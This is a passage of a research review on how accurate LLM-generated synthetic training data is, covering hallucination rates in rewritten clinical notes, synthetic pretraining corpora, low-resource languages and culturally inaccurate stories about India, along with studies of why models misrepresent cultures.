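When a teacher is given a source document, it can restate facts instead of recalling them. Rewriting the document is the easiest task of this kind, since the document contains everything the teacher needs. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) had three small open models rewrite 4.6 million hospital notes. For a sample of the notes, they used Gemini 2.5 to split both versions into atomic claims and compare them. Precision is the share of claims in the rewritten note that the original supports, and recall is the share of the original's claims that the rewritten note keeps.

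Mistral, the better of the two models in the published comparison, had a precision of 97.2% and a recall of 81.2%. Llama had 90.3% and 58.7%. A rewritten note contained 105 claims on average for Mistral and 68 for Llama, so these precision figures mean about three unsupported claims per note for Mistral and between six and seven for Llama.

Long notes were harder to rewrite. When Llama rewrote a long note in one go, only 30.9% of the original claims survived, compared with 79.4% when it rewrote the same kind of note in chunks of about 150 words. But chunking also raised the number of unsupported claims from about 10 per note to about 39, because precision fell from 90.4% to 86.8% while the number of claims per note rose from 101 to 297. A model given only a fragment tends to fill in the missing context with something plausible.

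Misreading the clinical context was the most common error. The models also confused shorthand, for instance by mistaking blood pressure values for respiration rates. They sometimes made up names and dates where the hospital data had blanks to protect patients. Filling these blanks makes the rewritten text more fluent but adds details the source doesn't support.

Grounded generation goes further than rewriting, because the teacher writes something new about the source. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a Stanford doctoral dissertation, describes one such method, EntiGraph. The teacher lists the people, places and ideas in a document and then writes about how they relate. Yang used GPT-4 Turbo to turn 265 articles and stories, totaling 1.3 million tokens, into 455 million tokens of synthetic text.

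The researchers labelled 150 random sentences from the output. They judged 53.2% to be subjective, and found that the source supported 94.4% of the others. That second figure is based on only about 70 sentences, about four of which lacked support, and its 95% confidence interval is 88.9% to 98.6%. The researchers were also evaluating their own method. Still, the figure is encouraging for a method that expands its source 350-fold.

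The measured error rate is higher when claims are grounded in tables of figures. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) generated claims from data tables and had two LLM judges check them. For 16% of the claims, at least one judge did not accept the claim as true. This probably overstates the problem. One judge had been rejecting any rounded number until the researchers changed its instructions. When the researchers read 100 of the claims, they found that the disagreement was typically due to how they had presented the data.

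### What grounding leaves

Grounding lets a teacher model take a date of birth from the source instead of guessing it, but it can also multiply any mistake in the source. SYNTH's developers generated a hundred questions from every source passage, so one wrong date on Wikipedia could be repeated consistently in dozens of records.

Grounding also works less well when the source is short. For about 40,000 of its articles, SYNTH uses only the opening summary and generates a hundred questions from each. If a summary contains five facts, the questions must either repeat them or ask for something that isn't there. SYNTH eases this problem by giving the model a second, related passage with each question.

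In a small language, the whole article may be no longer than such a summary, and there may be no related article to add. SYNTH is poor evidence about that situation because about 80% of it is in English and most of the rest is in a handful of European languages.

### What the filters test

Pipelines usually discard some records after generation, but seldom because the records are false. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) presents a method for generating pre-training text. Before each large batch, its researchers had an LLM judge check whether a generated document was relevant to the document that prompted it, was a near-copy or repeated itself.

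Developers sometimes keep answers that a check has marked wrong. For the s1K dataset, Yang and colleagues collected 1,000 difficult problems, mostly in mathematics and science, with solutions written by a Gemini model. An LLM grader with access to the reference answers accepted 53.6% of the solutions. The team kept the rest because it wanted to teach the process of reasoning more than the answers. In a later version, the accepted share rose to 63.0%.

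The selection procedure probably made the figure worse. To keep the problems hard, the team removed those that either of two other models could solve, and the teacher is more likely to get the remaining problems wrong too.

### Counting false documents

The same dissertation reproduces the most direct measurement of false content in a large synthetic corpus, which comes from *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*. In that paper's method, a model trains on pairs of related documents from an ordinary web corpus and learns to write the second when given the first. It then generates new documents from real ones, without a stronger teacher model or hand-written prompts.

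The generated text starts from a real document but is not grounded in it. For example, one synthetic document that started from an encyclopedia entry on the 1984 film *The Karate Kid* is a review of the 2010 remake. It misidentifies Jaden Smith's character as Johnny Lawrence, a character from the original film.

The researchers sampled 10,000 real documents and 10,000 from each of two synthetic corpora. They produced the smaller corpus for an experiment with a training budget of 200 billion tokens, starting from 10 billion tokens of real text. The larger belonged to an experiment with a budget of one trillion tokens and started from 50 billion. An LLM judge sorted the documents as follows:

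| Source | Factuality undefined | No factual error | Factual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real documents | 31.44% | 66.74% | 1.81% |
| Synthetic, 200-billion-token setting | 34.43% | 50.47% | 15.09% |
| Synthetic, one-trillion-token setting | 31.91% | 59.43% | 8.65% |

The smaller synthetic corpus had about eight times as many documents with errors as the real one, and the larger synthetic corpus had nearly five times as many. Yang attributes the improvement to the larger supply of real text, from which the model learned more facts and how to stay closer to the subject.

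Nearly a third of the documents in every row have "undefined" factuality. The judge used this label for text that is mainly opinion, or that concerns personal, obscure or unverifiable subjects. Web text contains many diaries and reviews, so a model that imitates it will produce them too. Among the remaining documents, the share with errors is 2.6% for real text, 23.0% for the smaller synthetic corpus and 12.7% for the larger one.

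The undefined shares are similar in size but mean different things for human and synthetic text. One synthetic blog post mourns an aunt, Tante Leni, who once gulped champagne from a parcel at the bank where she worked. A human author would probably have been describing a real aunt, but this one almost certainly never existed. On the wider definition of hallucination, which includes claims that nobody can verify, much of this undefined third would count as hallucinated in the synthetic corpora.

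The accuracy of the error column also depends on the judge, which evaluated each document without any reference material. It could easily miss a false detail about a minor footballer, and it could also object to a true one. For example, the published list of detected errors includes a complaint that the glue brand UHU is based in Germany, not the Netherlands, but the document had only placed the brand's owner, Bolton Adhesives, in the Netherlands. The main experiments also used models with three billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. The rates show that generation can add a lot of error to a corpus, but they do not estimate how much a pipeline built on a late-2026 model would add.

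### Memory, rewriting and grounding compared

The 3% to 10% rate for rewriting can't be compared directly with the 9% to 15% rate for synthetic web documents, because the first is the share of claims that are unsupported and the second is the share of documents that contain errors. If a rewritten hospital note has three unsupported claims on average, most notes may well contain at least one, and the rate for rewriting would be far higher if counted by document. The clinical judge also had the original note for comparison, so it could detect small departures that a judge without a source would miss.

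*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared two of the methods under the same conditions, training over 1,000 models. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model either rewrote web pages or wrote textbook chapters from memory on topics drawn from web pages. Models trained only on the textbooks were notably worse at predicting ordinary text than models trained on the original web pages. Models trained only on the rewritten pages did about as well as those trained on the originals, but fell behind at larger model sizes. Given enough data, training on a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds ordinary text reached the same quality five to ten times faster than training on ordinary text alone.

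This favours rewriting, but not necessarily because rewritten text is truer. Kang and colleagues measured how well the students predicted text and did not count false statements. Textbooks that all sound alike could produce the same result even if every sentence were correct.

For a comparison of error rates on the same questions, the best evidence here happens to come from Armenian. Trivedi, Shaikh and Sharma (2026), in *So, How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate on Low-Resource Languages?*, asked three models 50 Armenian questions, once with a paragraph containing the answer and once without. The reported hallucination rates were:

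| Model | With the paragraph | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| HyGPT 10B, built for Armenian | 24% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 30% | 42% |

The paragraph helped every model, especially HyGPT, which had the highest error rate without it. For Llama the difference is three answers out of 50, which could be chance. The middle column should worry anyone who generates text in Armenian, because it shows that the models got about a quarter of the questions wrong even when the paragraph they were given contained the answer.

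### Smaller languages

Trivedi and colleagues also asked four models 99 questions in Burmese about mpox, a viral disease. Hallucination rates ranged from 5% to 19%, depending on the model and the style of prompt. These rates are lower than those for Armenian, but they don't show that Burmese is easier for the models, because the questions and most of the conditions were different.

A model can also get a low hallucination rate in Burmese by giving vague answers, because an automatic classifier compared each answer with a reference and counted only contradictions as hallucinations. SeaLLM, a regional model with only 1.5 billion parameters, had one of the lowest rates, at about 5%, but between 40% and 50% of its answers were very generic. The classifier was also unreliable in Armenian. People who checked its work found that it had labelled most answers neutral, meaning that it could not determine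 whether they agreed with the reference.

The researchers also did not ask the same questions in English, so the experiment can't show how much of the error comes from the language. It does show that models such as Gemini 2.5 made frequent mistakes in Armenian. Newer models know more, but the gains on AA-Omniscience don't show how far that improvement extends to Burmese or Armenian.

Anikina and colleagues compare languages directly, but in simpler text. They had four open models generate short labelled examples in 11 languages for three tasks: recognising what a user wants from a virtual assistant, sorting sentences by topic, and telling positive reviews from negative ones. They then trained a small classifier on the generated examples and another on the same number of real ones.

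The most reliable method was to show the teacher ten real examples of each category in the target language, then have it review its own output and discard bad items. For the virtual assistant task, adding a description of each category worked slightly better. With that combination, the classifier trained on generated English scored 2.3 points below the one trained on real English, on a scale of 100. The gap was 9.3 points in Swahili and 14.3 in Welsh. With only the description and no examples, the Welsh gap was 28.2 points, so adding a hundred real sentences, ten for each of the task's ten categories, and a round of checking cut it by about half. Using a larger teacher reduced the gap only slightly. With the best method, averaged over all tasks and languages, the gap was 6.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 5.6 for the 70-billion-parameter one.

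These scores measure whether the examples are useful. Most of the examples, such as a request to set an alarm for seven, cannot be false because they make no claim about the world. The teacher's review tests whether an example fits its category, so it would accept a Welsh sentence correctly labelled as geography even if the sentence put a mountain in the wrong county.

The same reservation applies to a follow-up, *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026), which adjusted the teacher's internal activations while it wrote. This made the data more varied and often produced better classifiers, particularly in low-resource languages.

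## How generated text misrepresents cultures, and why

Researchers can use a map to check whether a sentence puts a Welsh mountain in the wrong county. To check for cultural errors, they have to ask people who live in the place described, because no reference work covers what people in a particular town eat at weddings or call their aunts. The most detailed evidence of this kind comes from TALES, a study by Bhagat and colleagues of generated stories about India.

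### Seven kinds of misrepresentation

The TALES categories come from a preliminary study with 24 people at an Indian academic institution. They read English stories that GPT-4 had written about festivals, weddings, childhood and daily life in the places they came from, and explained what was wrong. Their complaints fall into seven groups:

| Category | What the story describes | What a reader objected to |
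|---|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | Stalls near the Golden Temple in Amritsar sell chicken tikka | Selling meat there would violate religious custom |
| Unlikely scenario | Decorations fill the streets of Pune for a wedding | A whole city does not celebrate one person's wedding |
| Cliché | The smell of filter coffee wakes a South Indian household | Many people there prefer tea |
| Oversimplification | A wedding in Kolkata has rangoli, a floor decoration | The local form has its own name, alpana |
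| Factual error | A character visits the Guntur Uppala Kambam market | Guntur has no such market |
| Linguistic inaccuracy | The narrator has an aunt called Phuphaji | The word means an uncle, the husband of one's father's sister |
| Logical error | Maya goes to the temple and meets the priest, Father Thomas | A priest with that name would be in a church |

Clichés and oversimplifications are opposite failures. A cliché overuses details that outsiders associate with a place, while an oversimplification replaces a local detail with a generic or national one. Either can be true. The reader who objected to the mention of filter coffee, for example, acknowledged that South Indian families do drink it.

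The categories overlap. The name Father Thomas counts as a logical error because it contradicts the setting, but a writer with basic knowledge of Kerala's Hindus and Christians would not have made the mistake. The market in Guntur is an ordinary hallucination, although it concerns a place in India.

### What readers across India found

For the main study, Bhagat and colleagues recruited 108 annotators from 71 Indian cities, towns and villages. Each read five stories about a place they knew, some in English and some in one of 13 Indian languages. Six models generated the stories from prompts such as a visit to a local market or a tourist's stay with a family, with a target length of about 1,000 words. The annotators highlighted and categorized each error.

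The 540 stories contained 2,925 marked errors. At least one error appeared in 88% of the stories, and the average story had 5.42, or roughly one for every five sentences.

Stories in languages with a moderate amount of digital text, such as Hindi and Tamil, had 56% more errors than stories in English. In languages with less text, such as Odia and Malayalam, the number of errors roughly quadrupled. Most of the increase came from linguistic errors. Cultural inaccuracies fell from 0.8 per story in English to 0.7 in the middle group and 0.4 in the lowest, which Bhagat and colleagues attribute to the stories in those languages having fewer local references to get wrong. A Malayalam story may therefore contain fewer cultural inaccuracies than an English one and still be worse, because it is less grammatical and less specific.

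Population made a smaller difference, but it was more clearly connected to culture. Stories about places with fewer than 100,000 people had about one more error than stories about cities of a million or more. Cultural inaccuracies and factual errors increased the most.

The models also differed considerably. The researchers measured how much local detail each story included, accurate or not, by having GPT-4 pick out culturally specific items such as dishes, garments, rituals and place names.

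| Model | Errors per story | Specific items per story | Share of items misrepresented | Relatability, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5 | 45.7 | 8.6% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 87.1 | 4.5% | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.2 | 73.5 | 7.1% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 75.9 | 8.3% | 3.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 6.5 | 62.0 | 10.9% | 2.8 |
| Aya 32B | 7.8 | 69.6 | 11.4% | 2.7 |

Llama made the fewest errors per story, but it also included the fewest specific local items. Its error rate per item was almost twice that of Gemini, which included nearly twice as many items. A developer who chose a teacher model by counting errors per story would choose Llama and get the blandest text of the six models. Aya, which its developers designed to be multilingual and multicultural, came last on every measure except the number of specific items.

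The 88% figure needs careful interpretation. The study included no stories by human writers, so it is unknown how often annotators would mark problems in a Delhi novelist's story set in a village in Odisha. The annotators had also just been trained in the seven categories and were looking for examples. Only one person read each story, so it is also unknown how often two people from the same town would agree. All six models are much less capable than the best ones now available.

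Highlighting also misses omissions, because readers cannot mark the metro station, the call centre or the exam results that a story never mentions. The study probably understates this problem.

### Invented idioms

Fabrication and cultural error overlap most clearly in idioms, because an expression is an idiom only if a community uses it. *FFE-HALLU* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) tested six models on Persian idioms and proverbs. In one task, the models had to supply an idiom for a meaning given in Persian. In another, they had to find a Persian equivalent for an English idiom. Each task had 200 items, and two native speakers judged the answers.

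Persian speakers have an expression about a special thread spun separately for a person who feels superior to others. One model instead answered with "a mouse in a haystack", which is not a Persian idiom. The researchers counted this as a hallucination, but counted a real idiom with the wrong meaning only as incorrect.

In a third task, the models had to judge whether 200 fake idioms were real. Some were genuine idioms with small changes. For example, one replaced the moon with the sun in the Persian proverb that the moon will not stay behind the clouds. The table gives the percentage of fabricated answers in the first two tasks and the percentage of fakes that each model accepted as real in the third.

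| Model | Fabricated from a meaning | Fabricated in translation | Fakes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20.5% | 25% | 14.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 31% | 61.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.0% | 56% | 21.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.0% | 62% | 33.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 39.5% | 76% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.5% | 94% | 20.8% |

The translation figures include word-for-word translations of the English, so they do not mean Qwen invented a new proverb 94% of the time. A literal translation would still put a non-existent Persian idiom into a training set.

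Qwen rejected most fake idioms but produced fake ones itself in about seven cases out of ten. It was also one of the two teacher models for UPDESH, where native speakers rated its text well. These results do not conflict, because UPDESH does not include Persian and gave the model Wikipedia pages to work from. The idiom results do suggest that a teacher model's ability to recognise mistakes is a poor guide to whether it will avoid them.

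Even the recognition scores are less reliable than they look. Hosseini and colleagues asked about each fake twice, once with "is this real?" and once with "is this fake?", and averaged the results. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 3.5% of the fakes as real under the first wording and 63% under the second. A model that tended to answer "no" to both questions would produce the same pattern.

### An early test with training questions

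*Can LLM Generate Culturally Relevant Commonsense QA Data?* (Putri, Haznitrama and colleagues, 2024) examines multiple-choice questions about everyday life, written in Indonesian and Sundanese. Such questions are closer to the usual material of a fine-tuning dataset than stories and idioms are. Sundanese has 34 million speakers in western Java but little digital text. The work dates from late 2023, when GPT-4 Turbo was the best generator available, so its error rates are now mainly of historical interest, but its comparison between two ways of making the questions is still useful.

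The researchers' first method was to adapt questions from a well-known English dataset. They picked about 2,000 that did not suit Indonesia, such as those mentioning snow or American names. GPT-4 Turbo rewrote these for Indonesian readers, and Google's translation service then translated the Indonesian into Sundanese. The researchers had first tried adapting the questions directly from English into Sundanese, but 90% of a trial sample contained errors, about half of them hallucinations. For a question about a bald eagle, the model sensibly substituted the Javan hawk-eagle in Indonesian, but in Sundanese it produced *garuda puspa*, or "flower eagle", a bird that does not exist.

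The second way was to have GPT-4 Turbo write new questions directly in each language, starting from topics that people had chosen. Putri and colleagues then checked samples of both by hand, counting even a typing mistake as an error:

| Share without errors | Indonesian | Sundanese |
|---|---|---|
| Questions adapted from English | 75.3% | 15.2% |
| Questions generated directly | 68.7% | 51.0% |
| Answer options adapted from English | 62.7% | 38.6% |
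| Answer options generated directly | 93.0% | 58.7% |

Direct generation worked much better than adaptation in Sundanese. But the adapted questions were translated by a separate system, and translation mistakes were their most common fault. The result therefore reflects the quality of machine translation into Sundanese in 2023 more than whose culture the questions described. Direct generation had language problems too, since nearly a third of the Sundanese answer options contained Indonesian.

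The cultural faults were subtler. When the model had to replace a foreign animal or object in the adapted questions, it often chose the komodo dragon, a famous Indonesian animal that few Indonesians have seen in the wild. The directly generated questions tended to be generic. Given the topic of *kerupuk*, or crackers, human writers asked about *kerupuk rambak*, a particular kind, while the model asked what crackers are usually made of. Putri and colleagues found no fault with such questions, and a filter would not remove them, but a dataset full of them would teach a student model very little about Indonesia.

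### Do models lack the knowledge?

The most obvious explanation for these errors is that the teacher model lacks knowledge of the culture. Bhagat and colleagues tested this by turning the errors in their stories into 1,683 questions, called TALES-QA. One story wrongly placed a statue of the Manipuri commander Paona Brajabashi at the Polo Ground, so one question is where in Manipur the statue stands. GPT-4.1 drafted the questions, and people from the relevant regions corrected or rejected them.

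The six models correctly answered an average of 76.9% of the questions in English and 59.8% of those in Indian languages. Bhagat and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge cannot explain most of the errors in the generated text, because the models usually answer correctly when asked.

On questions about mistakes in their own stories, the six models averaged 76.3% in English and 59.6% in Indian languages, almost exactly the same as on the full set, which also covered other models' mistakes. If a model's errors came from gaps in its knowledge, it should have done worse on questions about its own mistakes. A mistake in a story was therefore hardly any sign that the model did not know the fact.

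The percentages may overstate how well the models would do when writing. About 43% of the English questions are multiple-choice or true-or-false, so a model can get many of them right by guessing. The questions can also hint at the answer. One asks which of three dishes people do not typically serve at wedding feasts, which strongly suggests that one of them is out of place. A model writing about a wedding has to notice the problem without such a hint. Even if the scores are accurate, the models got about a quarter of the English questions and two-fifths of the others wrong, so missing knowledge must account for some of the errors.

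The lower score in Indian languages is hard to interpret because each question is in the language of its source story, so the two scores come from different sets of questions. A model may also know a fact but struggle to understand a question about it in Odia.

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate these two problems by asking about 80 models the same questions in English and in a local language, for 13 languages. Some questions were about local culture and some were culturally neutral. They estimated each model's ability, θ, from a standard formula in educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer rises with θ and falls with the difficulty of the question. They then calculated three differences:

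LocalGap = θ(cultural, local language) − θ(cultural, English)

GlobalGap = θ(neutral, local language) − θ(neutral, English)

KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

GlobalGap measures how much a model loses simply by working in the local language. Subtracting it from LocalGap gives KnowledgeGap, which should be the part that depends on culture. For Telugu and Nepali, which had the least digital text of the 13 languages, GlobalGap averaged −1.22 and LocalGap −0.27, so KnowledgeGap was 0.95. A model with an even chance of answering a question correctly in English would have about a 23% chance in Telugu or Nepali if the question was neutral and about 43% if it was cultural. KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language.

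Zhang and colleagues conclude that models often access local knowledge better through the local language, but that their weak command of the language hides this. If so, part of the drop in TALES-QA comes from weak language skills rather than a lack of cultural knowledge.

Translation could account for some of the effect, so its size is uncertain. The neutral questions were translated from English into the local language, while the cultural questions were translated from the local language into English. If translation makes questions harder, it lowers GlobalGap and raises LocalGap, and both changes increase KnowledgeGap. Native speakers removed poor translations of the cultural questions, which should reduce the problem but may not eliminate it.

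### Where knowledge really is thin

India appears often in training data, though its regional traditions may be underrepresented, so it is a poor case for studying missing knowledge. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, studied 110 cultures instead. They used OLMo-7B, a small model whose training text is public and searchable, and had it complete sentences about what a neighbour of a given nationality probably eats or wears, 300 times for each culture and topic.

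They then searched the training text for each item the model had named. If documents mentioning an item were unusually likely to be about one culture, they classed the item as memorised for that culture, as with miso soup for Japan. Of the 110 cultures, 97 had at least one memorised food, but only 45 had any memorised clothing. Cultures that appeared in more documents had more memorised items, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food.

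When the model had little training text about a culture, it often used details from another culture, usually one with more training text. For example, it associated Koreans with kimonos and Chileans with churrasco, a Brazilian style of barbecue. This probably explains some of the cultural inaccuracies in the TALES taxonomy, particularly real rituals and garments attributed to the wrong culture.

Li and colleagues studied only one small model, and larger models certainly retain more. But for the least documented cultures, their result supports missing knowledge as an explanation, which TALES-QA seems to weaken. The extra errors in stories about small Indian towns also fit this explanation, since they were mostly cultural inaccuracies and factual errors, the kinds that missing knowledge should produce.

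### English assumptions

If models encode more cultural knowledge than their stories show, one possible reason is that they fall back on assumptions from English text.

Translated prompts can introduce such assumptions, as the questions about snow show, but models make the same mistakes with prompts that haven't been translated. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*. When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answered orange, although pumpkins in Japan are mostly green. It answered green when the question mentioned Japan.

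Seven models answered questions that offered an American answer and a local one, such as which of two names is more likely. They answered in Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali with no country mentioned, and in English with a sentence saying where the user lived. The English version usually scored more than ten percentage points higher, and the largest gap was 68 points, for a small Aya model in Bengali. Part of this gap comes from the change of language, but adding a single local word to the prompt, such as the name of a dish or a currency, closed most of it. The models contained the local knowledge but did not apply it until the prompt indicated the place.

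In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) found a similar default in 32 models. They wrote questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the emergency phone number or the legal drinking age, and asked them in 12 languages without naming a country. In the 11 languages other than English, the American answer appeared in about 50% of responses. If the models had answered for countries where people speak the language, their answers would have matched the American one by coincidence about 26% of the time.

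Most of the excess came from the 17.5% of responses in which the model gave the correct local answer but unnecessarily added the American one. In another 6.5%, the model gave the American answer instead of the local one. For example, when asked in French when the constitution was signed, it answered about the US Constitution of 1787.

In these experiments the errors occur without translation, so translation is not a necessary cause. It could still contribute indirectly, because developers often train multilingual models on translated text, and English assumptions may be in the model before anyone gives it a Turkish prompt.

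The models' tendency to default to America also cannot explain most of the problems in TALES, because every story prompt named an Indian location and the models did not have to infer one. Readers complained about Indian details such as jasmine and filter coffee, not American ones such as Thanksgiving.

### What happens after pre-training

Another explanation is that models learn about many cultures during pre-training and lose some of that knowledge, or the habit of using it, in later training. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, looked for evidence in the training data. They had a language model label 5.6 million items from ten datasets according to whether they contained cultural content, from festivals and food to social norms and stereotypes. The share varied enormously between datasets for different stages of training:

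| Stage | Dataset | Items with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | CulturaX | 65.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Dolci Instruct | 12.1% |
| Training on preferences between answers | UltraFeedback | 17.9% |
| Training on reasoning | OpenThoughts | 0.8% |

The paper describes a steady decline, but the share rises between the second and third rows. The overall drop occurs mainly because mathematics, which seldom includes cultural content, makes up about 42% of the labelled fine-tuning data and 89% of the reasoning data.

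The first row is also not quite comparable with the others. The labelling model read whole documents for pre-training but only the prompts for the later stages, and prompts are usually much shorter, which leaves less room for cultural content. The pre-training sample has the same number of documents from every language except English, so it is far more multilingual than the raw corpus. The share of cultural items still drops within one subject, from 88% to 49% in the humanities and arts, but some of that drop could come from the labelling model reading prompts instead of whole documents. Human annotators also often disagreed about what counts as cultural.

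A smaller share of cultural content does not by itself show that models forget anything. Sahu and colleagues ran two relevant experiments with small models. In the first, they further trained an already fine-tuned model on only the cultural part of a fine-tuning dataset. Its score on NormAd, a test of social etiquette in different countries, rose by 0.2 points. Its score on BLEnD, a test of everyday local knowledge, fell by 0.8, and its mathematics score fell by 5.

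In the second experiment, they kept the whole dataset and labelled the examples by cultural type, subject, task, location and language. Compared with training on the same data without labels, the NormAd score rose by 8 points and the BLEnD score fell by 1. The gain on NormAd therefore came from the labels, since no cultural content was added. This result is easier to reconcile with the view that models have trouble telling when a piece of knowledge applies than with the view that they fail because the content is missing. However, it is only one experiment, and any of the labels could be responsible for the gain.

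Mor-Lan and colleagues provide more direct evidence that later training changes behaviour. They compared models that had only been pre-trained with versions of the same models trained to follow instructions. The instruction-trained versions gave American answers more often in every model family.

The reason seems to be a change in style more than a loss of knowledge. Models that follow instructions tend to offer several answers to an ambiguous question, usually including the American one. Across models, the increase in answers per question had a correlation of 0.95 with the increase in American answers. The same change made the models fairer to small countries that share a language with larger ones. Listing the emergency numbers for five countries makes an assistant's answer thorough, but a list like that would look strange in a short story.

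### The pull towards the typical

None of the explanations so far accounts well for clichés. A model that puts jasmine in every story about South India does not lack information about jasmine, and it is not defaulting to American assumptions.

Language models favour probable text, and the most probable detail about a place is the one that writers mention most often. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, generic items such as chicken, rice, jeans and shirts each appeared in the model's responses for at least half of the 110 cultures. These items were 4% of the different foods the model named but 79% of its food responses, and 11% of the different clothes but 91% of its clothing responses. Items memorised for a particular culture made up 4% of food responses and less than 1% of clothing responses. Nearly all the generic clothes appeared at least a thousand times as often in the training text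 as the memorised ones.

This explains oversimplification better than cliché, since jeans, for example, are not a stereotype of Chile. Clichés seem to appear when the prompt emphasises the culture. Veselovsky and colleagues had five models write short stories in several languages, with and without a sentence naming the country. Naming it made the stories more alike for all five models, though only slightly for GPT-4o, and an LLM judge rated them more stereotyped. Naming the country can therefore correct a detail such as the colour of a pumpkin but make the story worse. This is a problem for anyone generating cultural training data, because prompts for stories about a place such as Kerala usually name it.

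The same researchers found a way to reduce the problem that also gives evidence about its cause. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal activations with and without cultural context, then added that difference to its activations while it was writing. The stories became more local without becoming more uniform, and they were less stereotyped than when the prompt named the country. Since the model's knowledge had not changed, the clichés could not have come from a lack of alternatives. However, the judge was again a language model, and readers in Turkey or Bangladesh might disagree with its judgments.

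Models also give similar answers to requests that aren't about culture. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Across 100 open-ended requests, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, on a scale where unrelated answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. This comparison exaggerates the contrast, because people's answers to the same request would also be more alike than their answers to different requests. It is still striking that 25 models from different companies gave the same metaphor so often.

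Later training probably strengthens the tendency. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises research finding that people who compare answers for preference training tend to favour the more conventional one, even when both are equally correct. The effect is not universal, according to the same paper, because some models produce more varied text than the human text they are supposed to match.

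Repeated details can sometimes be traced to specific training data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno on why models keep writing about a man called Elias and a lighthouse. In one open model, they traced the pattern to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. A similar number of stories could presumably lead a model to repeatedly mention one flower when writing about South India, although nobody seems to have checked.

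### Tracing culture through a model's layers

All of this evidence comes from what models write. *CulTrace* (Yu, Arora and colleagues, 2026) looked inside three small models while they answered questions about ten countries. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each passing a set of numbers, called activations, to the next. The researchers trained a second model, a decoder, to describe a layer's activations in words. They could then ask the decoder which culture the activations represented at every layer.

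For a question about snacks in South Korean shopping malls, the early layers yielded nothing relevant. The decoder's output mentioned snacks from layer 8, and snacks in Japan from layer 10 to layer 14. Korea appeared at layer 18, and the model's answer, a filled pancake called hotteok, appeared at layer 22. For most questions, the topic appeared first, then the country and then the answer.

The right country first appeared in later layers for places with less training text. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, it first appeared at layer 12.8 on average for China and 13.2 for the United States, but at 18.4 for Azerbaijan and 21.9 for Algeria. In earlier layers, the decoder often gave a neighbouring country or a whole region, such as North Africa for Algeria. Its most common wrong answer was Japan for Llama and the United States for a small Gemma model.

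This resembles the borrowing that Li and colleagues found, and it suggests how a model might describe a Korean person wearing a kimono. If the model has not identified the right country by the time it starts to generate the name of a garment, it could easily name one from a neighboring country.

The method has weaknesses. The decoder is itself a language model, so some of the preference for Japan may come from the decoder rather than the model under study. The questions were short, in English, and always named the country or culture. Yu and colleagues show that late recognition is more common for countries on which models tend to do badly, but not that it leads to wrong answers. The method also does not show why recognition is late. A model might have learned too little about Algeria, or it might have learned enough but initially favor more familiar places.

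### Telling the causes apart

At least in English, models can usually answer questions about the details of Indian culture that generated text gets wrong, including details they got wrong themselves, so missing knowledge is not the main reason for these errors. It is still unclear whether this holds for small towns and poorly documented cultures. Bhagat and colleagues report their TALES-QA scores by language but not by size of town, so the scores don't show whether models know less about the places they describe worst.

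The effects of pre-training and later training are harder to separate. Pre-training could produce a story full of jasmine because jasmine is common in text about South India, and later training could do so because people preferred the stories that had it. The natural test would be to give the TALES prompts to a model before and after instruction training and have people from the same regions mark both sets of stories. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared models before and after instruction training, but on short factual answers, where a list of countries can pass for a good response. The result might well be different for stories.

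Repeating the work outside India would also help. India has many languages and a large technology industry interested in studying them. The seven categories came from English stories by a single model, read by people with an average age of about 24 at one academic institution. Readers in Algeria or Bolivia might have complaints that fit none of these categories.

The right remedy depends on the cause. In the invented reply about Onam, with its palms and wooden boats, the developer could check whether the teacher model can describe how people in Kochi get to work and what they do on the holiday when prompted directly. If it can, giving it more documents about Kerala may not help much, and the developer would do better to change the prompt or choose among several drafts. If it can't, no prompt will supply the missing knowledge, and the developer needs a source document or a writer from Kochi.

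## What fine-tuning on false or unfamiliar facts does to a model

Fine-tuning a student model on the invented reply about Onam, which gives the wrong year for Kerala's statehood, could harm it in three ways. The student could learn the false date and repeat it. It could learn to supply a date whenever a prompt seems to call for one, whether or not it has learned the answer. Or the training could damage other knowledge, so that the student starts to give the wrong year of statehood for a neighbouring state that it used to get right.

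Fine-tuning on correct text can also harm a student model or teach it to hallucinate, if the text contains facts the model has not learned before. Much of the evidence therefore comes from experiments in which every training answer was true.

### Learning the false statement

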